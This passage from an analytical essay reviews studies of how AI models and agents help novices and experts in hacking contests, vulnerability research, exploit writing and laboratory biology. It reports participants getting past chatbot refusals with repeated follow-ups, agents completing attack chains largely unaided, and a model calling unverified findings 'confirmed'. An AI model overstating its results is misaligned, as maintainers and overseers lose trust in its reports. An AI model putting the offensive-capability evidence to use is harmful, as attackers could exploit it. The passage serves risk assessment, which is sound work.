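### Correcting an agent that is stuck

The best available test of correcting an agent during a run comes from a hacking competition. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, players look for weaknesses in specially prepared programs and files to recover hidden text, the flag, which proves they solved the challenge. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges worth 7,700 points. They also gave the same challenges to four autonomous agents, each with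 three different Claude models, and allowed up to three attempts per challenge.

The best agent, a company's own product running Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 of the 17 challenges and scored 4,900 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $95. Results depended heavily on the software around the model. With the same model, the coding agent Claude Code solved 11 challenges, while two agents built specifically for such contests solved seven and three. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to long-range planning and to letting the agent install and use ordinary tools as needed. The scores also reflect a little human selection, because the researchers tried six versions of the instructions for Claude Code and reported the best.

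None of the 12 combinations of agent and model solved any of the five challenges that the best agent failed. That agent's developers then retried those five with a person watching the run and stepping in, a method Tang and colleagues call pair hacking. They solved two, which raised the score to 5,700 and would have won the contest.

One of the two was a reverse-engineering challenge, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. The agent had used up its budget trying to start a graphical program on a machine with no display. A person with reverse-engineering experience intervened three times. They told the agent to study the code without running it, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted it to inspect more of the program. Anyone could have fetched the file, but it takes some training to know that the program need not be run, and the agent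 had not discovered this in its own attempts.

Here correction succeeded where restarts had failed, as the arithmetic predicts for a task the agent always fails. It also took little of the expert's effort, since the agent still did most of the work. But the sample is five challenges, and three remained unsolved. The agent's own developers provided the help, and they would know its weaknesses better than most attackers would. Nobody gave the agent further unaided attempts with the same extra budget, or put a novice in the expert's place. A CTF challenge also has a definite solution and a flag that confirms it, whereas an intruder may not know whether a weakness exists.

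### What people did with the same assistant

Of the 95 people in the contest, 41 took part in the human side of the study, and 34 of those were undergraduates. They had a chat assistant with a choice of models, including Sonnet 4.5. Tang and colleagues surveyed them before and after the contest and read 2,299 messages from 38 of them. Everyone in the study had the assistant, so the results can't show how well they would have done without it.

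The highest scorers reported strong security knowledge and a lot of experience with AI, but eight of the top ten had been to two or fewer contests before. Among people who had little security knowledge but were experienced with AI, 64% reached intermediate to high scores and 91% solved more than one challenge. Among those who had neither kind of experience, 85% solved one challenge or none. Tang and colleagues infer that skill with AI partly made up for missing security knowledge.

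The groups behind these percentages are small, and the paper mostly omits their sizes. The percentages fit groups of 11 and 13 people, which total 24, but the paper's table lists only 22 participants with low security expertise. If the sizes are roughly right, the gap of about ten people in 11 against two in 13 is still unlikely to be due to chance. The reverse finding, that security knowledge does little for people inexperienced with AI, is much weaker because it rests on three people, two of whom solved at most one challenge.

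A bigger problem is how the study measured skill with AI. Participants reported how many security challenges they had already solved with AI, and the study counted those with more than five as having high AI expertise. Unless they misreported, the "novices" in the successful group had therefore each solved at least six such challenges before. The result shows that people who rate their security knowledge as low can do well if they have practised with AI on similar puzzles, but not that general skill with AI, of the kind an office worker might have, replaces knowledge of security.

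A person who only passes text between the model and the computer corrects hardly any of the model's errors. Before the contest, most participants said they preferred to understand the AI's commands before running them. But their messages show that they usually ran the command and pasted the output back, with a median delay of 23 seconds, and rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions after review. On harder challenges, participants with little security knowledge kept following a wrong approach because they could not tell that it was wrong. The challenge author, who reviewed a sample of the logs, saw the same failure in the autonomous agents.

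Many of the weakest players requested a solution to the whole challenge and, when that failed, repeated the request in the same conversation. This is a poor way to restart because the conversation still contains the earlier mistakes. Tang and colleagues report that these repeated requests succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' tasks in general. However, their appendix defines the 13% as a failure rate, so it is unclear from this figure whether retrying helped.

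Better players told the model what they had observed, proposed explanations and included the relevant error messages. High-scoring teams tended to hand over whole challenges early in the contest, presumably to collect the easy points, and later broke the harder ones into smaller tasks. Lower-scoring teams delegated more as time went on. On the hardest of three challenges that the reviewer examined closely, one team that added its own knowledge completed the first part, which no autonomous agent did, while another team that added little made no progress.

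One participant with no security experience instead asked the assistant to explain things, then used the answers to set it better tasks. They solved several challenges and had the second-highest score among those with no experience. They said their greatest limitation was not knowing what questions to ask. A determined novice can evidently learn some of what it takes to correct an assistant within a day, but this is a single case, and most of the others did not.

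### Randomised trials and the arrival of agents

Only a trial that assigns AI access at random can show how much difference the AI made. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports one that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use leading chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants worked through three chains of attack tasks, each leading from a first question to a completed operation.

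Most differences in completion rates were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. If the two skill groups were equal in size, each had about 39 people with AI and 39 without, and a comparison between groups of that size has a margin of error of roughly 20 points.

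Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the AI seems to have given people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, without improving their work on every later task. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these figures were not significant either. Refusals slowed participants down. Half of those with AI access met at least one, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups to get past it.

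*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) reported significant improvements when people with little experience of network data used a language model to detect intrusions. The task was defensive. Judging data is also a much smaller job than carrying out an attack through a series of dependent steps, since an error in one judgement need not affect the next.

Another comparison points to larger gains for skilled teams. Hack The Box, a company that runs security competitions, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams over three days and 36 challenges. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, with weaker results for less-skilled teams. The comparison was not randomized, so the best teams may just have adopted agents sooner, and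 the figures come from the company itself. RAND's larger estimate for novices concerns whether people using chatbots completed an easy attack at all, while Hack The Box counted how many challenges each team completed, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

RAND's participants used chatbots, so they had to carry out the advice themselves. In April 2026 the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. These included the chains that almost none of the participants had completed in eight hours with a chatbot. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions, and otherwise intervened only minimally, to get round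 processes that had stopped responding.

Both the models and the way of using them had changed, so the retest does not show how much each contributed. Tang and colleagues' best agent used a model that participants could also use in a chat window, yet it outscored most human teams. This hints that part of the improvement may come from removing the person who copies commands back and forth.

The retest is evidence against the claim that human help makes an agent's reliability unimportant. In 2025 the novices had AI help, a whole working day and good reason to try again, but they still could not make up for the chatbots' mistakes. A few months later the agent completed the same tasks largely by itself, so the person running it no longer had to solve them. The agents' own reliability brought the attacks within reach of unskilled people. An expert still helps on tasks the agent cannot yet finish,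 such as the five left unsolved in the university contest, but the tasks that need an expert are getting harder as agents improve.

Sperisen and colleagues ran the agent themselves, so they did not test whether novices could install it, choose a target and notice when it had stopped. They also saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the same system. This suggests that attackers could build on earlier, incompletely repaired break-ins, but it also means that not every solution started from an untouched target. The challenges had no one defending the systems, and the researchers call for future tests to include defenders. The test conditions are fairly close to those faced by an attacker who can search the internet for unpatched machines and skip the difficult ones, as a low-skilled operator did in a campaign against firewalls, but not to those faced by an attacker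 who has to get into one particular, well-monitored company.

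## Field reports from lawful vulnerability research

In the controlled tests, researchers built the targets and knew that a way in existed. People who look for unknown flaws in real software don't know whether there are any to find, and most of what an AI model gives them may be wrong, so much of their work is sorting real flaws from false reports. Security researchers and software maintainers do this work lawfully, and some publish their failures as well as their successes.

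### What a vulnerability report is

A vulnerability is a programming mistake, or bug, that somebody could use to do harm, such as reading private data or taking over a computer. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. A researcher who thinks they have found a vulnerability usually writes privately to the program's maintainers, explaining the problem, the versions it affects and the harm it could do. A good report includes a reproducer, a small program or script that triggers the bug on the maintainers' own machines.

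The maintainers have to decide whether the fault is real and whether it matters for security. Running the reproducer usually settles whether it is real. Judging whether it matters requires knowing what the program is supposed to do. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool that runs in phones, cars and servers. He says that people often report behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about, and that his team treats a fault as "just a bug" if it needs a combination of settings nobody would use. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the security team investigates each report and explains any rejection. The team grades a confirmed vulnerability from low to critical and gives it a CVE number, the standard public identifier. A reporter who sends no reproducer leaves the team to build one and verify the fault.

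### One new flaw in a hundred runs

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), the security researcher Sean Heelan published an unusually complete count of an AI model's hits and misses. He tested OpenAI's o3 on ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He had already found a vulnerability there while auditing the code by hand. To see whether o3 could find it too, he gave the model about 3,300 lines of relevant code and ran the same request 100 times. o3 found the vulnerability in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66, and Heelan counted 28 false reports. These figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report. About 22% of the reports were correct. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the vulnerability in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

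Heelan then supplied about 12,000 lines, and o3 found the known vulnerability only once in 100 runs. But in the other outputs he noticed a report of a similar, real vulnerability that he had not known about. He put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. That is close to the 2% share of good outputs in the precision example, where an operator who wrongly accepts one bad output in ten ends up with mostly bad ones. The discovery also involved luck, since if o3 had a 1% chance of finding the new vulnerability in each run, 100 runs would miss it 37% of the time.

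Heelan supplied a lot of knowledge before and after the runs. Beforehand, he worked out which code the model needed to see, told it what class of flaw to look for and described how the module works. To recognise the real report afterwards, he had to follow an argument about how several connections to the server interact, and he had recently found a flaw of the same class in the same module. o3 had no tools, so it could not test any of its claims. A novice with the same outputs would have had little to judge them by except how convincing each one sounded.

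Heelan realised from the new report that the fix he had proposed for his original vulnerability was inadequate. He went back to o3's earlier outputs and found that some had already described the problem. He doubted that he would have read every report closely enough to notice, given how many were false.

These results come from a 2025 model that could only read code. Agents can now build and run a program, so they can test a suspected flaw before anyone reads about it. Reports to the curl project over the following 18 months show how much of Heelan's sorting this testing has replaced.

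### Two streams of reports to curl

From 2019 to January 2026, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg credits it with 87 vulnerabilities, for which it paid more than $100,000. The money also gave people a reason to submit AI output they had not checked. In an interview for RedMonk's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, he said the AI had often made something up, such as a nonexistent function.

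Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 20% of the year's submissions were "AI slop" and that about 5% of all submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities by early July. The 5% includes reports written without AI. Hardly any of the valid reports can have been recognisably AI-assisted, because the first accurate AI-assisted report Stenberg knew of came from Google's Big Sleep team on 11 August 2025. The 20% is not an error rate for AI, because he could count only the AI use he noticed and "slop" refers only to bad reports.

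That September, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of more than 200 potential issues. *A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that the project merged about 50 fixes from it. Few of the other issues were complete false positives. Most were too minor to fix, or the maintainers disagreed with them. Rogers then sent two more lists, of 47 and 158 issues.

The quarter and the 5% measure different things, because most of what Rogers found was ordinary bugs. Willison's *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports* quotes Stenberg's first reaction, which was that the list might contain one or two actual security flaws. That would be 1% or less, a lower share than in the submissions he was complaining about. The list was welcome partly because Rogers presented it as potential issues. Bounty hunters, by contrast, labelled every report critical, Stenberg complained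 in a talk covered by LWN.

The tools probably differed as well as the people. Rogers had tested several code analysers that use AI, and worked mostly with one called ZeroPath. In *Retrospective*, he described trying them on curl as a calculated decision, since the project was known for denouncing AI slop. The tools behind the false reports are mostly unknown. According to LWN, curl added a form asking reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. In comments relayed by Slashdot's *AI Slop?*, Stenberg credited both the "powerful tools" and the "clever human".

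The comparison leaves out a third contributor, the maintainers. Stenberg and a colleague did most of the work of reviewing the first list within a couple of days, and the project set aside about three-quarters of it. Rogers showed skill in choosing a good tool and dealing openly with the project, but curl experts made much of the final selection. An attacker with the same list would have had to find the one or two items that mattered without their help.

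### What changed in 2026

Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 16 January 2026 reported that curl had received seven submissions within sixteen hours, some of them real bugs but none a vulnerability. Curl's bounty ended on 31 January. In March curl returned to HackerOne, the reporting site it had briefly left, and the false reports had almost disappeared. In April, Stenberg wrote in *Approaching zero bugs* (2026) that almost every report now involved AI and that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had risen to 15–16%, at least as high as before the surge in AI reports. By May curl was getting more than one report a day, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026).

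When someone asked on social media what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". But curl had stopped paying, which removed a reason to send junk. That may explain why the junk disappeared, though not why good reports increased. Developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. Better tools are therefore the most likely main cause.

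It is less clear that the new reporters are novices. Most have never sent curl anything before, and many use pseudonyms, so the project knows little about their skills. Some may be experienced researchers who previously worked on other software. Stenberg believed in May that anyone with time and a willingness to experiment could now find security problems. If he is right, the tools now supply some of the expertise that Heelan needed a year earlier.

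Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* lists 81 curl vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026 by mid-November. In late April, the total for curl's whole history was 188. The maintainers could not keep up with judging reports. They refused all vulnerability reports in July, and since 26 October they have handled low- and medium-severity reports in public so that outsiders can help. An attacker searching the same code has less sorting to do than the maintainers, who must answer every report, because the attacker can stop at the first flaw that works.

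### Letting software check the findings

In automatic verification, software tries to trigger a suspected flaw and keeps the finding only if the fault occurs. If this worked perfectly, an operator would not need to recognise a good finding. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, an early trial of unattended bug-hunting. The competing systems had to find flaws planted in real programs, including curl, without human intervention. Stenberg later judged curl's planted flaws fairly straightforward. He suspected that the real obstacle was the number of other potential issues the systems reported, so the difficulty was again in selecting the right findings.

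In May 2026 curl's security team received a scan by Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most capable models, that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covers and one was an ordinary bug. The model had verified its findings by inspecting the source code again rather than by testing them.

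Human expertise did not guarantee that a high share of reported issues would be vulnerabilities either. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues of varying severity. As of Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026, the curl team had confirmed one as a vulnerability.

The largest review covered findings that came with reproducers. On 5 November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source programs for vulnerabilities, sent curl 45 findings that it classed as vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed five, or 11%. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The last finding got the problem backwards, and making the recommended change would have created the vulnerability it reported.

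So 41 of the 45 findings, or 91%, identified real faults, although only one in nine was a vulnerability. In Heelan's larger test, the figure was about one in fifty. The two tests used different programs and ways of counting, but the improvement is large. Reproducers probably account for part of it, since an imaginary fault is hard to reproduce. But reproducers do not show whether a fault matters, and most of the scanner's claims failed because the fault did not. On this evidence, software can now reject many false faults, but people still have to pick out the vulnerabilities.

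The same scanner might do better than 11% on other code. curl had recently raised its requirements for calling something a vulnerability, and developers had already searched its code with several AI tools, so the easier flaws were gone. But the 11% overstates the scanner's usefulness to an attacker, because the team graded all five confirmed vulnerabilities as low severity.

In September Luna Tong, who works at Anthropic, used the company's scanner to find a much more serious vulnerability, one of the worst in curl for a long time. Her report contained a complete reproducer, and the security team confirmed the flaw within hours. Stenberg still thought an attack would most likely just crash the program, because a takeover required many conditions that differ between systems. A reproducer can quickly show that a flaw is dangerous even when an attacker would still need to do a lot of work to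 exploit it.

### Exploits that nobody had tested

An exploit, a program that uses a vulnerability to attack a system, should be easier to check than a vulnerability report because it either works or fails on a suitable test machine. In October 2026, many people evidently published untested exploits for two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that researchers found the flaws with an AI model's help, but that a person decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004.

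After the official patches came out on 21 October, hundreds of exploits that did not work appeared online, and the security community had to check each one, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. That account is based on research by Google, which described a wider flood of exploits written by language models that "are claimed to work but don't". Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reported that some non-working PHP exploits were circulating even before the patches. We can't calculate a failure rate from the hundreds of failures, because people with working exploits had good reason to keep them private.

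ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* reported that the security company VulnCheck had built a working exploit for several versions of PHP. Decoy servers set up to attract attackers later recorded a successful attack, though under conditions that favoured the attacker, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. Someone with the skill to set up a vulnerable test server could have told a working exploit from the false ones. A novice who tried them on real websites would have seen mostly failures, with no way to tell whether the exploit was broken, the site had been patched or its settings were unsuitable.

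Success can also be hard to recognise, even for professionals. The security company Sophos first reported that attackers had exploited the flaws at one of its customers, then withdrew the report after further analysis showed only scanning and failed attempts. About three weeks after the patches, ITPro reported millions of attack attempts and only a handful of confirmed break-ins. False exploits may have contributed to that low success rate, but the flaws were also difficult to exploit outside a demonstration, and some break-ins may not be known yet.

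None of this testing requires a skilled person. Google's researchers also found an attacker's system that runs the exploits it drafts, with no human involved. A novice with such a system would no longer have to judge whether an exploit looks right, at least where software can recognise the result of a successful attack.

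## Controlled trials with novices in biology

Weapons work is harder than cyberattacks for an operator with an unreliable AI model, because software can test an exploit but not a laboratory plan. The best evidence on how much harder comes from trials that gave novices AI help with lawful biology tasks.

### Why laboratory work is hard to check

Results come slowly in biology. In the worked example, one success takes about eight runs. That is a day's work if each run lasts an hour, but two months' work if each run is a week-long experiment. Running the experiments in parallel would be faster but requires more people and equipment.

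A failed experiment is also hard to learn from, because the plan may be wrong, a material may have spoiled or the person may have made a mistake. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of being right, and a novice can carry out a correct plan one time in five. After one failure, the chance that the plan is right drops only to 44%. After five independent failures, it is still 25%. For an expert who can carry out a correct plan nine times in ten, a single failure lowers the chance to 9%. Testing a plan therefore requires practical skill, and a novice without it cannot tell whether to replace the plan or try it again.

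Even an experiment's result can be unclear. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced 100 routine test tasks in November 2026, described ambiguous images and conflicting observations as part of everyday laboratory work.

Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, attributes this skill, including the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate procedures need, to hands-on mentorship. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs points out that water, equipment and local expertise differ between laboratories, so a written procedure that worked in one needs changes in another. It disputes the claim that step-by-step instructions and troubleshooting from AI remove the barrier. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*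 (2025), a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, therefore counted uplift as real only if AI raised an untrained person's practical skill enough for them to do the work competently.

### A randomised trial at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of AI help with practical laboratory work, which took place in the summer of 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. They were randomly split into two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 people had only the internet. The models ran without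 safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick what they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant items. They could repeat a task as often as time allowed. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group had produced them.

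The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2% of that group) completed all three, as did five people with only the internet (6.6%). This one-person difference is not evidence that AI helped or hindered them.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rate without AI was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the completion rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

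Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes no effect and even some harm, but it makes a fivefold gain on a typical task very unlikely. Gains on single tasks also did not appear to multiply along the sequence. Three successive gains of 1.42 would make completion nearly three times as likely, but the model's estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32. One reason may be that AI helped most with growing cells, which more than half of the participants could do without it.

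In that task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner. AI also helped people get started. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but not at the final completion of DNA assembly. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likewise describes a positive trend but no significant advantage on the most demanding measure.

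Heavy users of AI did no better at growing cells than light users. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may be better than text for teaching techniques such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. People with AI came to think it less helpful over the weeks, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped them.

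### Wrong advice that novices carried out

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the low completion rate was only partly due to novices lacking the hand skills to carry out good plans from the AI. Working with researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND, they reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA-assembly task. Before any handwork, participants had to choose the right components and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

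The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones. But many had also requested extra components and then used a wrong combination. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong components, and four more used the right components with the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench.

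These novices could start over more easily than many attackers could. They had unlimited attempts, and a testing service told them within a day whether the DNA they had made was correct. About half still ended the trial with a plan that could not work. The service could show that an attempt had failed, but the novice had to work out why. An expert might have rejected the plan before starting. Hong and colleagues similarly suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or know what to ask next. The novices' catch rate, d in the earlier arithmetic, was low for errors in the plan, even though they had a good test of the product.

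### Novices and models at a screen

Computer-based tests measure a novice's judgement separately from their hand skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared four groups: novices with only the internet, novices who also had several leading models from 2025, experts with the internet but no AI, and the models alone. "In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" means that knowledge can serve peaceful or harmful ends. The study defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, answered the knowledge questions, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer coding tasks.

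Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio. The share of correct answers was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about 3.4 times as high.

On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, unaided novices scored 5%, experts 22% and assisted novices 28%. On questions about working with human pathogens, the corresponding scores were 10%, 31% and 41%. Experts outscored assisted novices in molecular biology, 33% to 25%. The comparison favours the novices, who had up to an hour and a half for each question while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

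Models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI help. In molecular biology, models alone scored 49%, nearly twice the score of novices using AI. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical research, models alone scored 61% and novices using AI scored 42%. In these cases the novices made the results less reliable, and they would have scored higher by submitting a good model's answer.

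A few more mistakes can cause a drop that large, because the molecular biology questions require the user to pick out every true statement from a list, and one wrong choice makes the whole answer wrong. With seven statements and independent errors, a score of 49% corresponds to judging about 90% of statements correctly and a score of 25% to about 82%, a difference of about one mistake in every twelve statements.

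Some of those mistakes probably came from overruling a model that was right. Zhang and colleagues describe generally high deference to the models' suggestions, but 83% of assisted novices tried to verify the output and 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Greater deference was associated with better scores. The percentages fit a total of 77, but the study had only 57 people, so some were probably counted once for each test they took. The 83% figure also covers all attempts to verify, which could have led novices to keep a right answer as well as to reject one.

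Other novices may never have seen the right answer, because they asked poor questions or used a weaker model. The 49% appears to be the best model's score, and a novice could not have known in advance which model was best. On the pathogen questions, where the paper gives the average score across models, assisted novices matched that average almost exactly.

Novices' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. When they reported being completely certain, those with AI were right about 45% of the time, and those without it about 35%.

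People did appear to improve on the models' performance in one test, Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Assisted novices scored 28%, and the best model alone scored 21%. But the study used only 18 of the exam's questions, so 28% corresponds to five right answers. Zhang and colleagues also stopped collecting data on the exam early because a few participants had found some of its questions online.

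AI gave no advantage on a long virology design task, where unaided novices scored 58% and assisted novices 53%. Both groups had received the key scientific paper in advance, so much of the benefit elsewhere may have come from AI helping novices find the right knowledge. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

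### From the screen to the bench

The 3.4-fold gain in on-screen work is above the whole interval for a typical bench task. The people and tasks differed, but the two results are also closer than they look, because a large relative gain can leave a low success rate. A laboratory project raises a series of questions, and someone then has to carry out the answers by hand. Someone who answers 17% of hard questions correctly would get two independent ones right about 3% of the time.

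AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work, but AISI cautioned that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the support a PhD researcher gives in the laboratory. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet.

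Transformer also quotes AISI's finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", which involve handling physical samples, with AI. This is consistent with the Hong trial, in which a few novices completed the core tasks with AI and about as many completed them without it.

Both studies suggest that novices cannot tell good advice from bad. On computer-based tasks, the models were often right, and novices who deferred to them did better. In the DNA-assembly task, novices lost weeks acting on the models' advice, which was often wrong. Deferring is better only when the model is more reliable than the person, and novices have little way of knowing when that is.

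If models gave better advice, more novices would succeed at the bench, since about half of those who attempted DNA assembly failed because of a poor choice that involved no lab work. But hand skill would still limit them. If the 41% success rate among people with a workable plan is typical, most novices would still not complete DNA assembly within eight weeks, even with perfect advice.

### Newer models and trained biologists

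Nobody seems to have published a randomised bench trial with 2026 models. Writing for METR (2026), a senior author of the Hong trial observed that in-depth studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles. His trial, for example, ended in August 2025, but its results appeared in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had already replaced the models the participants used.

Newer models may help novices more. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions much better, which would help novices in particular because they are the most likely to leave out something important. This finding concerns the quality of the advice, so it gives reason to expect greater uplift in a new trial but does not measure it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, also cites work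 showing that current models can guide a user accurately through recovering a virus, but this does not establish how often a novice could follow such guidance successfully.

Trained biologists are the least tested operators. The Hong trial excluded them, and the experts in Zhang and colleagues' study worked without AI, so neither study shows what experts can do with a model. According to the review, specialists will probably gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting more than new basic competence. Experts in neighbouring fields might use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that expert users can test and revise far more designs than before. Experts who also have to test those designs at the bench would gain less, because experiments still take time.

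The few trials that gave trained biologists AI tested only written work. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2024, the accuracy of experts' plans rose by 0.88 points out of ten and that of students' plans by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a clearer gain. PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though even their best plans were not fully viable.

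These results are consistent with the idea that people who can judge a model's advice benefit more from it, but they cannot show how much of that benefit would carry over to laboratory work. A laboratory trial with experts would need harder tasks than the Hong trial used, because specialists could complete many of those without AI. Its results would be directly relevant to the thresholds that AI developers set for chemical and biological risks.

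### Determined teams

All these trials may understate what a determined team could do. Participants in the Hong trial had 156 hours of laboratory time, about four working weeks. They worked alone and could not study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help. A serious group could practise for years, divide the work and recruit people with the skills it lacked. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

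In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, the materials, and simplified versions of some tasks. They never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project or hide what they were doing. Hong and colleagues say the results do not show that the successful novices could set up a laboratory or complete such a project on their own.

The historical reply to the objection is that money and determination have not been enough before. In a 2014 study of past biological weapons programmes, which Zhang and colleagues cite, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that the programmes rarely achieved the expected results, however much their sponsors invested, and identified a lack of specialised knowledge as the greatest barrier. Money can pay for equipment and staff, but a group still needs people who have learnt to work together on the particular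 problem, and much of what they learn applies only to their own laboratory.

That history is good evidence against assuming that a well-funded team will succeed. It is weaker evidence about AI, because none of those programmes had an assistant that could answer questions at every step. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology had already weakened parts of the tacit-knowledge barrier. The Hong trial partly supports this view. Its planners expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Far fewer completed the whole core sequence, so the barrier seems to have weakened more for some tasks than for others.

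Also, not every member of a team needs tacit skill. One trained biologist could reject unworkable plans, demonstrate techniques to the others and work out why an experiment had failed. The Hong trial deliberately excluded this kind of help, so its 5.2% completion rate does not show what such a team could do with AI.

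## Attack reports in which the operator reviewed the agent's work

The biology trials did not test skilled people working with AI at the bench, and few of the controlled cyber tests paired an expert with an agent. Some real attackers are skilled, and two campaigns show in some detail how they divide the work with AI agents. One is an espionage operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025, and the other is a breach of Mexican government bodies that began in December 2025.

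### What incident reports can show

Incident reports describe real attacks and usually come from a company that detected the attack or examined what the attacker left behind. Their main advantage over tests is that the targets were real organisations, with whatever defences they had and no guaranteed way in. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and a competition challenge always has a solution. The operators in these reports also decided for themselves how much help to give the agent.

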